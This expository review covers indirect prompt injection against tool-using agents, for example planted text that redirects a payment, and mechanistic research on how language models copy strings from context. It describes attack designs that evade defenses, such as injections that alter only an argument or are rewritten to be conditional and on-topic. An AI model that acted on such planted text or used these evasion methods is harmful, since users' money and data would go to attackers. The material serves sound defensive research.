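# Verbatim copying and prompt injection in tool-using AI agents

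## What it means for an agent to act on copied text

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with a set of tools. A tool is a function that the surrounding program can run for the model, such as an inbox search, a bank transfer, or a shell command. The model only writes text, so to use a tool it writes a *tool call*, which names the function and gives a value for each of its arguments, such as the recipient of a payment. Those values are often strings that the agent has just read. The agent should copy an account number exactly, for example, because one wrong digit could make a payment fail or send it to the wrong account.

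Some of what an agent reads comes from strangers, who can plant text in a web page or an email that leads the agent to do something its user never asked for. The resulting action often contains a string that the attacker chose. The idea that copying makes these attacks work may be partly right, but it combines three claims that lead to different predictions.

### The loop and the context

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe the loop in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. The program starts with a system prompt, in which the developer describes the tools and sets rules for the model's behavior. It adds the user's request and sends the whole text to the model, which responds with a tool call or a final reply. If the model calls a tool, the program runs the function, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. The loop repeats until the model gives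 a final reply.

The *context* is all the text that the model sees before its next step. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) writes one step of the loop as Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ), meaning that the next context is the old one plus the agent's action *a* and the tool's output *o*, both word for word. The context therefore keeps growing, and OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* warns that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn and use up the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can handle at once. Programs trim the context to prevent this, and the agent can then copy only the text that remains. For example, *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions an OpenAI trimmer that shortens tool outputs of more than 500 characters once they are over two turns old.

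A model reads its context as one stream of text, with tags marking where each part comes from. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the tag on a tool result is meant to signal that the model should use the outside content but never obey it. A text's *source role* is whether it counts as an instruction to follow or as data to process. Ordinary software keeps code and data strictly apart, but nothing in the context enforces such a boundary, so the model has to work out which text is which as it reads.

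### Indirect prompt injection

*Indirect prompt injection* exploits that missing boundary. The attacker cannot access the system prompt or the user's request, and controls only outside material that a tool will fetch, such as a product review or a comment on a software project. The attacker plants text there to make the agent do something its user did not ask for.

Prompt injections already appear on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,387 confirmed instances on 11,722 pages, from a search of 1.2 billion web addresses and two catalogues of internet-facing servers. About 70% of them were in parts of the page that browsers don't display. Many came from site owners trying to keep AI crawlers off their content, which is hardly an attack in the usual sense. In trials with 13 models, compliance with the injected instructions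 peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. The models only had to summarize pages, so these figures are a poor guide to what an agent with a payment tool would do.

Whether a string is an injection depends on its context. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with a sentence telling the reader to send the finished report to a certain address. An agent asked to summarize the document should treat that sentence as part of the content, while an agent asked to work through the document's steps should send the report.

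Choi and colleagues also distinguish two ways that planted text can affect a model. In *instruction injection*, the model takes the text as an instruction and pursues the attacker's task. In *data injection*, it takes the text as trustworthy data and continues the user's task using values supplied by the attacker. Chang and colleagues make a related distinction based on an attack's intended effect. Some attacks add or replace actions, while others leave the sequence of actions unchanged and alter only an argument or an answer. A guard that checks only which tools the agent calls, and in what order, will miss an attack that changes only an argument, such as the destination account for a payment the user expects.

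### Alice and Mallory

Suppose a user tells an agent to send Alice her half of a $90 dinner bill. The request does not include Alice's account number. The agent calls a lookup tool, finds the number in the result, copies it into a transfer call and pays her $45.

A second run starts the same way, except that someone has planted text containing Mallory's account number in the material the lookup returns. The agent copies that number and pays Mallory. The planted text might order the agent to pay the new account, or it might simply look like Alice's entry. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) presents both runs in slightly different form.

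Both runs copy a string from a tool result and use the same legitimate transfer tool. *Provenance*, a record of where a value came from and the steps it passed through, would trace both strings to the lookup, unless it were detailed enough to show who wrote each part of the result. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, argues for tracking individual arguments because a harmless tool becomes unsafe once its values come from an untrusted source. The runs differ in *authorization*, which is whether the user's request permits the action, not what text influenced it. Copying cannot be the fault in itself, because the user chose to pay Alice and an agent that refused to copy from tool results could not have paid her.

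### Verbatim, derived and generated values

The transfer to Alice also shows that an agent fills arguments in different ways. Her account number is a *verbatim* value, because it appears word for word in the context. The amount of $45 is *derived*, because it does not appear in the context and the agent computes it from the bill. If the agent adds a payment note in its own words, the note is *generated*, meaning that it has no source in the context. *Value copying* is filling an argument with a verbatim string, whether or not the string's source is trustworthy.

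Ma and colleagues have a more formal version of this. They describe a value *v* by a source *e* and a transformation *t*, with *t*(*e*) = *v*; copying is the case where *t* changes nothing. Their concern is with judges, models that check an agent's tool calls, and they use text matching to sort argument values into five groups:

- values visible in the part of the dialogue that the judge sees
- values that appear only in the fuller history
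- values that match after reformatting, such as a date in another notation
- defaults from the function's description
- values with no match

Visible and history-only values are verbatim in the sense used here, and a reformatted date is derived. A default is also verbatim, strictly speaking, because it appears in the tool descriptions, which are part of the agent's context, even though nobody in the conversation has mentioned it. The model inferred some of the unmatched values from the context and made up others, and string matching cannot distinguish between them.

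Matching can also mislead when a judge sees less than the agent did. In one of Ma and colleagues' cases, the agent correctly copied a vehicle's ID from a search result of 8,560 characters. The ID began at character 2,946, but the four judges saw only the first 1,000 characters and all rejected it. A short value such as "2" can cause the opposite error, because it will match something in almost any long context, whether or not the agent took it from there. Both errors can affect counts of copying in agent logs.

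### AgentDojo, the usual test bed

To find out how often an agent ends up paying Mallory, researchers need many such runs with a reliable way to score them. Most of the later studies share one source of these. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated environments: an office workspace with email and calendar, a Slack team chat, a travel agency and a bank. Each has a set of user tasks, 97 in all, and a smaller set of attacker goals. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gave 629 security cases in the first version. The bank, for instance, has 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals, hence 144 cases. One of its user tasks is to pay a bill whose details are in a file, so the legitimate job already requires the agent to take payment details from a tool result. (Newer papers count over 900 cases, as *Assessing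 Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) does, because the workspace has gained attacker goals.)

The planted text appears where outsiders' text normally would, such as in the body of an email. After the run, fixed functions check the simulated environment's state to see whether money moved and to whom. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over using another language model as the judge because a good injection might hijack that model too.

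*Attack success rate* is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. *Utility* is the share of the user's legitimate tasks that the agent completes, with or without an attack under way. Utility matters because an agent could avoid every attack by doing nothing.

The scores from 2024, when no model solved even two thirds of the tasks without an attack, are out of date. Researchers still use the environments, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through all four. But the original attacks are now much less effective. Chang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-Luna, with no added defense, on 40 workspace cases, and it completed every user task and fell for none of the attacks. They then rewrote the cases so that the planted instruction applied only under a condition, stayed on the user's topic, and altered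 an argument or an answer without adding an action. Attack success rose to 17.5%, or 7 cases in 40. They changed three properties at once, so the result does not show which one mattered, but it does show that a model can resist all the standard attacks and still be vulnerable to others.

### Three claims about copying

The first claim, the *supply claim*, is that copying supplies the values in an injected action. For example, an agent that makes an injected payment copies the recipient's number word for word from the planted text, whatever led it to pay. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) discovered by accident that the planted text needed to supply such values in *InjecAgent*, an older benchmark. They had GPT-4 write attacker instructions, and about 30% of these lacked a detail that the tool required, such as the currency for a Bitcoin sale. Agents stopped to ask for the missing details,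 so Zhan and colleagues added them by hand. The planted text in such a benchmark contains the required values by design, so a finding that successful attacks copy them partly reflects how the benchmark was built.

The stronger *presence claim* is that a string's mere presence in the context makes the agent more likely to act on it. The technical term is a *surface-form effect*, meaning the rise in the probability of writing a string that comes from its presence, apart from what the context says about it. Gumaan found one in small models whose own tool call had just failed. They became more likely to write the same call again, and most of the rise came from having the call's text in the context. The error message contributed little. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026), a follow-up with board-game moves and similar puzzles, found the effect clearly in four of eight models and the opposite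 in one. An agent's own failed call is also very different from an attacker's account number, so applying the presence claim to injection remains an extrapolation from these results.

The *role claim* is that the model treats planted text as an instruction, and copying only supplies the details. Ye and colleagues hold a similar view, arguing that models infer where text comes from by how it sounds and that the tags have little influence. Evidence from inside the model needs careful interpretation. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that a classifier may distinguish instructions from data using a model's internal state without having found anything that changes the next action.

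*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides the harm from untrusted text similarly. An agent may select a tool call that the user never intended, fill arguments with data that should not go there, or be swayed by slanted material that contains no instruction. A slanted product review, however, affects the agent through its meaning, and the presence claim concerns only the string.

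### What each claim predicts

The claims differ most clearly in their predictions about *attempts*, which are runs where the agent tries to make the attacker's payment, whether or not it gets the number right.

| Change to the run | Supply claim | Presence claim | Role claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the string | Attempts continue; the value goes wrong if the number itself is gone | Attempts fall | Attempts continue while the text still reads as an instruction |
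| Change its source label | Copying works as before | No change | Attempts rise or fall with the label, if the model relies on labels |
| Remove the command | The planted value still enters any action that needs one | The string is still more likely than if it were absent | No unrequested action |
| Weaken the model's copying | Attempts continue with wrong or missing values | Attempts fall | Attempts continue; actions with nothing to copy succeed as before |

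Paraphrasing is an imperfect way to test the effect of exact strings. An account number has no synonyms, so the experimenter must either reword the sentence around it or replace the number with a description. Gumaan replaced failed calls with descriptions, and 76% of the unwanted effect disappeared, which is consistent with the presence claim. Rewording a whole passage also tends to change its style. When Ye and colleagues rewrote the text of one attack to keep its argument but remove its style, success fell from 61% to 10%. The rewrite also changed the exact strings, but Ye and colleagues attributed the drop to the change in style.

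Relabeling planted text has a similar weakness. If models judge a text's role by its style, as Ye and colleagues think, changing the label may have no effect even if the role claim is true, so only a positive result is informative.

The best test of whether the role claim is a complete explanation is to remove the command. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, altered tool results to include plausible false values, such as the top revenue figure attached to the wrong store, but added no instructions. Across 118 data-analysis tasks and three agent frameworks, task success fell by 26 to 39 percentage points. False values can therefore spread without being presented as instructions. This fits the supply claim but gives little support to the presence claim, because the agents had requested those values and had good reason to use them. A proper test of the presence claim would put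 Mallory's number in the context but give the agent no reason to use it.

To weaken the model's copying, researchers interfere with its internals, such as induction heads, the attention components that find an earlier occurrence of a token and make whatever followed it more likely. Attack success rate alone can't distinguish the three claims when the attack needs an exact account number, because it counts only completed goals and would drop whichever claim is true. Researchers have to record attempts separately, or include attacks that need almost no copied values, such as unlocking a front door. They also have to rerun the payment to Alice, which needs her exact number too.

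The claims can all be true at once. In Mallory's run, the model may take the planted sentence as an order, the number's presence may change a close decision, and the transfer call will contain that number either way. Most studies test only one of these. Gumaan varied what the context said about a string but did not include an attacker. Tao and Yin removed the command but not the agent's reason to trust the value. Ye and colleagues examined roles without isolating the effect of the exact string.

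## How language models copy from their context

An agent that pays Alice must copy her account number exactly as the lookup tool returned it. Researchers have traced this kind of copying to particular components inside language models and have found other components that seem to represent the task a model is performing. If the two mechanisms are separate, a model could copy an attacker's account number without adopting the attacker's task, or adopt the task but copy the number incorrectly.

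The models in these studies are transformers, which split text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each token's position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to them. A layer contains several *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and usually an MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last position's vector into a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to write it next.

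### The induction circuit

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies *induction heads*, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If token B followed token A earlier in the context, and A has just appeared again, an induction head makes B more likely to come next.

The head cannot do this alone. B's vector initially contains nothing about A, so the second A has no way to find it. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, give this as the reason that the mechanism needs two layers. It works in three steps:

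1. A *previous-token head* in an early layer marks each position with the token before it, so B's position now carries a mark for A.
2. The induction head, in a later layer, compares the current token with these marks and attends to the position where they match, which is B's.
3. The induction head copies B's identity to the current position, which raises B's logit.

Steps 2 and 3 use different parts of the head. The *query-key* part does the matching by scoring each earlier position *j* against the current position *i*. The score is (Q hᵢ) · (K hⱼ), where h is the vector at a position and Q and K are matrices that the model learns in training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in an induction head, the query Q hᵢ encodes the current token and the key K hⱼ encodes the mark that the earlier head left. The head turns the scores into weights aᵢⱼ that add up to one. The *output-value*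 part does the copying by adding Σⱼ aᵢⱼ O V hⱼ to the current position, so the matrices V and O determine what the head passes on.

Muşat and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer, with one head per layer and no MLPs, to recall which label went with an item earlier in the sequence. The three steps are visible in its weights. The first layer's matching matrix makes each position attend to the one before it. The second layer's matching matrix compares the current item with what the first layer fetched, and the output matrix writes the label that the second layer found.

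To copy from context, a head must both attend to the right position and pass on useful information from it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that its method for finding the training examples that give rise to induction heads worked less well when it measured only the matching part.

### An account number, token by token

Suppose the model splits Alice's account number into four tokens: 48, 213, 907 and 56. They appear in that order in the lookup result, and the agent has just written 48 in its transfer call. The induction head then helps the model predict each remaining token.

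| Token just written | Where the induction head attends | Mark at that position | Token it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 213 in the lookup result | "after 48" | 213 |
| 213 | 907 in the lookup result | "after 213" | 907 |
| 907 | 56 in the lookup result | "after 907" | 56 |

The head cannot supply the first token, 48, unless the text before the number also repeats, as it might if the lookup result and the transfer call use the same label. It can also go wrong if the context contains another number that starts with 48, since a match on one token fits both. (Olsson and colleagues' definition allows a head to match several recent tokens, which would often settle the matter.)

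The rule applies to any A and B, regardless of who wrote them. Once the agent has started to write Mallory's number, an induction head will help finish it, just as it would Alice's. The rule doesn't explain why the agent started on that number.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that the mechanism is more complex than this in larger models. The worked example describes the basic circuit and leaves out much of what happens in a model that could run an agent.

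### Scoring heads on random text

To find induction heads, researchers give a model a sequence of random tokens and then repeat it. The model can predict every token in the second half by copying from the first half, but knowledge of language doesn't help because the tokens are random. Olsson and colleagues call a head an induction head if, on such text, it attends to the token that followed the current token the first time (*prefix matching*) and its output raises that token's logit (*copying*).

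Some later studies measure only the attention. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, repeat a sequence of 50 random tokens and record how strongly each token in the second copy attends to the token that followed its first occurrence. They average this over 1,000 sequences to get a score between 0 and 1. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top prefix-matching scores of 0.869 to 0.978 in eight small open models. A random head would score about 0.011.

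A high score is hard to interpret on its own. *Reading Without a Reader* also disabled the top head in each model (*ablation*) and measured the effect on the model's ability to complete copied sequences. In Pythia-70M, one of a family of open research models, the effect was 1.41 for the head and 2.16 for the MLP in the same layer. The induction head was clearly involved, but so was the MLP, which the scoring method does not examine.

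The number of induction heads also depends on whether the model has another way to copy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) added a dedicated copying component to models with 1.7 billion parameters. These models copied random sequences better than ordinary models did. At a sequence length of 128, they had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models.

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried to encourage induction heads by mixing short repeated sequences into the training text. In models of 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters, induction activity appeared in earlier layers than usual, but the models did no better at learning from examples in the prompt. A head can therefore score well on induction without the model relying on it much, and an ablation is needed to test how much the model relies on it.

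### Copying strings and copying meanings

A model has to copy a string of digits piece by piece, but it could also reproduce a sentence from its meaning. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found separate attention heads for these two kinds of copying in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

They used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the state from another run. They took each head's output from a run with repeated random tokens and inserted it into a run with nothing to copy. If this made the next token in the repeated sequence more likely, the head counted as a *token copier*. To find *concept copiers*, they used words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", inserted the head's output at the position just before the word, and checked whether the word's second token became more likely. A head that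 makes a token two steps ahead more likely is probably carrying the whole word.

The highest-scoring heads on the two measures were mostly different. Token copiers attended to the next token, while concept copiers attended to the end of the next word, where models tend to store the meaning of a word made of several tokens.

Feucht and colleagues then disabled each group in Llama-2-7B and gave the model lists of ten words to copy or transform. Without its token copiers, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. Disabling the concept copiers made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. The model could copy ordinary English words with either group disabled, since the other was enough. Results were similar in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, but the effects of removing token copiers were less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

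The difference was clearer in longer passages. With its top 32 token copiers disabled, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have repeated exactly. Llama-3-8B, given a short Python loop to copy, wrote different code that did the same thing.

The model presumably copies an account number through the token route, because the number has no meaning from which the model could rebuild it. A planted instruction to send money could work through the meaning route, without the model ever reproducing its words. The supply claim concerns only the values in an injected action, so it could be true even if copying has little to do with why the agent acts.

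Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, is a closer parallel to being swayed by text. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identified ten attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that carry a user's stated opinion into the answer. Only seven of the model's 1,024 heads met both criteria for an induction head, and none of the ten was among them. The ten heads also carried opinions that shared no tokens with the answer they supported, so the model was adopting the user's view without copying the user's words. A user's opinion still differs from an instruction planted by a third party, because the model has some reason to consider the user's views.

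### Retrieval heads

Agents often need to copy a string from thousands of tokens back, and the text before that string may not match what they are writing now. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that do this copying. They hid a sentence (the "needle") in a long unrelated text (the "haystack") and asked a question that only the needle could answer. They counted a head as copying a token when the token the head attended to most was in the needle and was also the token the model wrote. The head's *retrieval score* is the share of the needle's tokens that it copied.

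Only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a *retrieval head*. When Wu and colleagues disabled the 20 highest-scoring heads in a version of Llama-2-7B adapted to long texts, accuracy was 63.6%, compared with 94.7% after disabling 20 random heads. Without the highest-scoring heads, the model still wrote fluently but made up answers or left out details. Chat models used largely the same retrieval heads as their base models, so these results may apply to the chat models that agents run on.

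Bayram (2026) explains in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* that an induction head responds to a local repetition, while a retrieval head fetches a distant string needed to answer the question. In the account-number example, a retrieval head is therefore a plausible source of the first token, which induction alone could not supply.

Bayram's needle contained a random five-character code, similar to an account number. Disabling all 87 retrieval heads reduced accuracy from 100% to zero, while disabling 87 random heads had no effect. The same contrast held in a second model family. However, which heads counted as retrieval heads depended heavily on the scoring method. The heads selected using two different methods overlapped by only 22% in Qwen2.5-7B and 47% in OLMo-2-7B.

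Singha Roy, Jhaveri and Triantafyllopoulos (2025), in *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs*, found another problem with the scores. The original code inserted the needle with a special token that normally marks the beginning of a text. When they left this token out, the number of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with scores above 0.5 fell from four to two. Some heads may have been detecting the token instead of the answer. This could matter for agents because their contexts contain many markers that separate tool results from other text.

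The active heads also change from one token to the next. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 13 active retrieval heads at each step in Llama-3.1-8B, but 238 different ones over the whole output. Disabling the heads active at a given step did far more damage than disabling the same number from a fixed list of top scorers. Disabling a fixed list of heads might therefore leave much of an agent's copying intact. If injections still succeeded afterwards, that would be only weak evidence that they don't depend on copying.

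### Copy suppression

Some attention heads suppress copying. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined one such head in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Given the words "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because it is already in the context. The head detects this prediction, attends to "love" in the context and lowers that word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war". This process accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output across ordinary web text.

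A string's presence in the context can therefore lower its probability as well as raise it, and the surface-form effect in an agent's transcript would be the net result of the two. Suppression also complicates ablation studies. If an experimenter disables a head that copies too confidently, the suppressing head has less to suppress, so the output changes less. McDougall and colleagues found that suppression explained 39% of this kind of self-repair in a task where GPT-2 Small had to choose between two names.

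These heads seem to suppress copying in general, not only the copying of false or suspicious text. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested this in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. Their prompts stated a falsehood, such as that Australia's official language is Indonesian, and then gave the model the start of the same sentence to complete. Strengthening certain heads led to more true answers, but when the prompt stated the correct fact, the same heads worked against copying that too. So there is little reason to expect them to treat Mallory's number differently from Alice's.

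Models appear to learn to copy before they learn to suppress copying. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested Pythia models at many points in their training. Each test sentence mentions two people, say Mary and John, then mentions John again and breaks off as he is handing something over, so the right continuation is Mary. After 2,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name only 31.7% of the time, which is worse than guessing, because some of its attention heads were copying the repeated name. The head that later suppresses this name was still barely active. Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the fully trained version of that head into the early model, and repeated this with two larger models. The transplant alone produced 35% to 68% of the improvement the models made by the end of training.

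### Copying a string and picking up a task

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. For instance, a model given "hot: cold" and "big: small" will complete "tall:" with "short". The word "short" does not appear in the prompt, so the model cannot have copied it from there.

Olsson and colleagues suggested in 2022 that induction heads might account for most learning from context, perhaps by matching similar tokens as well as identical ones. Their evidence was causal for small models but mainly correlational for large ones. They measured learning from context by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which covers more than learning from examples.

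Other researchers then discovered *function-vector heads*, whose outputs represent the task the model should perform. If an experimenter inserts these outputs into a run without useful examples, the model performs the task. Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored a function-vector head by how much its usual output on a task helped the model when the answers were shuffled among the examples. Then they disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads of each kind and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt.

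Removing function-vector heads did more damage, but removing induction heads also seemed to matter. The two groups are hard to separate because heads that ranked high on one score usually ranked fairly high on the other, although few ranked in the top 2% on both. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test, leaving in place any induction head that was also a top function-vector head. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did about as little harm as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads that were not top induction heads still caused a large drop.

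By contrast, the broader measure from 2022 depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. The earlier and newer studies were partly measuring different abilities.

The two kinds of head may share an origin. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had started out as induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that induction heads also appeared first in models with around 3 billion parameters.

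Some ablations still show large effects from induction heads. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B classify short sequences by whether they followed a pattern, such as XHXH. Disabling three or more induction heads cut recall on the patterned sequences by 75.4% to 76.7%, and by 53.1% to 63.2% when the patterns were pairs of word categories. Sabry and Belz disabled the top 2% of induction heads in each layer of their ordinary models and tested them on tasks such as capitalizing a word or choosing an item from a list. Scores fell by 22.6%, 14.6% and 19.5% in the models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, respectively. Disabling random heads instead changed scores by +17.0%, −4.2% and −4.0%.

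These results don't necessarily contradict Yin and Steinhardt. Doan and colleagues chose heads by prefix matching alone, so some may also have been function-vector heads, and induction heads are best at recognizing repetition. Doan and colleagues also saw broken outputs after the ablations, which suggests more general damage. Sabry and Belz used models of at most 1 billion parameters, and in Yin and Steinhardt's smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

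The clearest separation of content (the word to translate) from task (the target language) comes from Feucht and colleagues, who moved head outputs between translation prompts in Llama-2-7B. When they moved the outputs of concept copiers from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, the model wrote the Spanish prompt's word in Chinese. When they moved the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the German prompt's word into English. The two groups of heads overlap, since in both Llama models the top concept copier was also the top function-vector head.

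If agents work similarly, disabling token copiers during an attack should make the agent get Mallory's account number wrong while still trying to pay her. That would support the role claim over the presence claim. But none of these experiments tested a model under attack. They used random tokens, hidden sentences or short lists of examples, mostly in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the models had no tools to call. A function vector also captures a task that the model has inferred from examples, while planted text usually gives its task as an order, and the model may process orders through other components. The overlap between legitimate and malicious copying is easier to predict. The same heads probably copy both Mallory's number and Alice's, which makes it harder to defend against attacks by altering attention.

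## Experiments that vary one string or its stated source

The presence claim is that having a string in the context makes an agent more likely to act on it. Researchers can test this without looking inside the model by keeping the task fixed, changing one string or its stated source, and measuring how the agent's next action changes. The strongest evidence comes from small models, right after one of their own tool calls fails. The effect of the string alone is harder to isolate in larger models because they also respond to a text's source and its usefulness for the task.

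### What a failed call adds to the context

When a tool call fails, most agent programs add the call and its error message to the context and ask the model to continue. The error should make the model less likely to repeat the call. To test this, Gumaan compared the model's probability of making the call before the attempt with its probability after the failed call and error were in the context.

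The record does two things. It puts the call's exact tokens into the context, and it tells the model that the call failed. To separate these effects, Gumaan also tried a neutral acknowledgement in place of the error message, which said only that the program had recorded the call. Let *C* be the context before the attempt, *a* the failing call, *e* the error message and *n* the neutral acknowledgement. The change in the call's log-probability then has two parts:

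- surface-form term: log P(*a* | *C* ⊕ (*a*, *n*)) − log P(*a* | *C*)
- semantic term: log P(*a* | *C* ⊕ (*a*, *e*)) − log P(*a* | *C* ⊕ (*a*, *n*))

The surface-form term is the effect of having the call in the context with no indication of whether it worked. The semantic term is the effect of replacing the acknowledgement with the error. The middle quantity cancels when the two terms are added, so their sum is the total change in the log-probability of writing the failed call again. If a model learned mainly from the error, the semantic term would be large and negative.

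Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with twelve tools. Gumaan made the failing calls by editing correct ones, for example by removing a required argument or making a tool's name plural. Larger models make rarer and harder mistakes, so using each model's own mistakes would have made differences between models difficult to interpret.

In all six models, recording the failure made the failed call more likely. The average rise was 17.38 nats (natural-logarithm units), and the surface-form term accounted for 83% of it. The semantic term was also positive but small, perhaps because the error message repeats the names of the tool and the faulty argument. Three of the models also tried to repair faulty Python programs. In that task, the error message made the faulty program slightly less likely, but having the program in the context typically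 had an effect about 61 times as large.

### From nats to odds

A rise of *x* nats multiplies a probability by e^*x*. The effect on failed calls was 1.03 nats per token, which multiplies a token's probability by about 2.8. A token with a probability of 1% would rise to 2.8%, and its odds would go from 1:99 to about 1:35. At probabilities this low, the odds and the probability change by nearly the same factor.

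The factors multiply across the tokens of a call, so a rise of 17.38 nats makes the whole call about 35 million times as likely. The final probability still depends heavily on the starting one, and a call that started with a one-in-a-billion chance would end up with a chance of only about 3.5%. Gumaan's failing calls were near misses, which a model might well have written anyway. A payment to a stranger that the user never mentioned probably starts from a much lower probability.

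Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct one and two other wrong ones, which is easier to interpret. The failed call's share of the probability among these four rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. The correct call shared most of its tokens with the failed one, so its log-probability rose too, but only by 4.30 nats.

When the models always wrote the most probable token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in an average of 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it. SmolLM2-135M, the smallest model, did so in 43% of cases, while Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B never did, even though the failed call had become more likely in those models too.

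### Testing whether the exact string matters

Gumaan tested whether any failure in the context makes any plausible call more likely by recording, in two of the models, the failure of a different wrong version of the call. The original wrong call was then 13.71 nats less likely than when the context recorded its own failure, so most of the effect depended on the particular string. The wording of the error made no measurable difference, whether it was a bare error category or a long explanation with a hint.

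Further copies of the call did make a repeat more likely, and their location seemed to matter. A second failure of the same call, which adds another copy in the agent's own turn, made a repeat 3.33 nats more likely. An error message that quoted the call, which puts the extra copy in a tool result, added only 0.71 nats, and in one of the two models the increase was indistinguishable from zero. The difference between these figures may not be due to location alone, because a second failure also adds a second error message. An attacker's text would appear in a tool result, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide to injection.

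This result also may not isolate the surface-form term. A context that contains the agent's own call shows that the agent already chose that call once, and the model may treat this as a reason to choose it again. The neutral acknowledgement removes any verdict on the call but not this information. Some of the 83% may therefore reflect what the record means and not just the tokens in it.

### Removing the string and forbidding it

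If the string causes the repetition, removing it should help more than telling the model not to repeat it. Gumaan replaced failed calls with descriptions of what had gone wrong, such as a badly formatted argument, and this removed 76% of the effect. In the two models also tested with a bare note that an attempt had failed, the note worked at least as well as the description, so the improvement came from removing the string. An instruction not to repeat failed calls changed the log-probability by 0.07 nats, in the wrong direction and well within the margin of error.

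Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 office tasks with up to six steps each.

| Change to the program | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 42% |
| Instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Description in place of the failed call | 16% | 33% |
| Failed attempt deleted | 80% | 33% |
| Failed calls blocked during generation | 8% | 42% |
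| Description and block together | 7% | 33% |

There were so few tasks that only deleting the attempt and blocking failed calls (with or without the description) produced changes clearly larger than chance would explain. The instruction raised the number of tasks solved, for reasons Gumaan could not identify, but its effect on repetition was uncertain.

Deleting the failed attempt was the worst option because it restored the context in which the model had made its mistake. The model always chose the most probable token, so it made the same mistake again. It could not have copied the failed call, which was no longer in the context. A match between an action and earlier text therefore does not prove that the agent copied the text, because the task can lead the agent to the same string twice.

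In one run, blocking the failed call led the model to add pieces of the error message to it as an extra argument. This avoided an exact repeat but didn't fix the call. The model appears to have copied from the next available text.

### How the effect changes with model size

SmolLM2 was the only family with more than one model in the test, so the evidence on size comes mainly from three models.

| Model | Total rise (nats) | Surface-form term | Semantic term |
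|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 23.92 | 21.69 | 2.23 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 18.62 | 16.08 | 2.54 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 13.91 | 11.67 | 2.24 |

The larger models copied less, but they made no better use of the error message. The link between size and copying was less consistent across model families. The rise was 21.50 nats in Qwen3-0.6B but only 13.91 nats in the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B.

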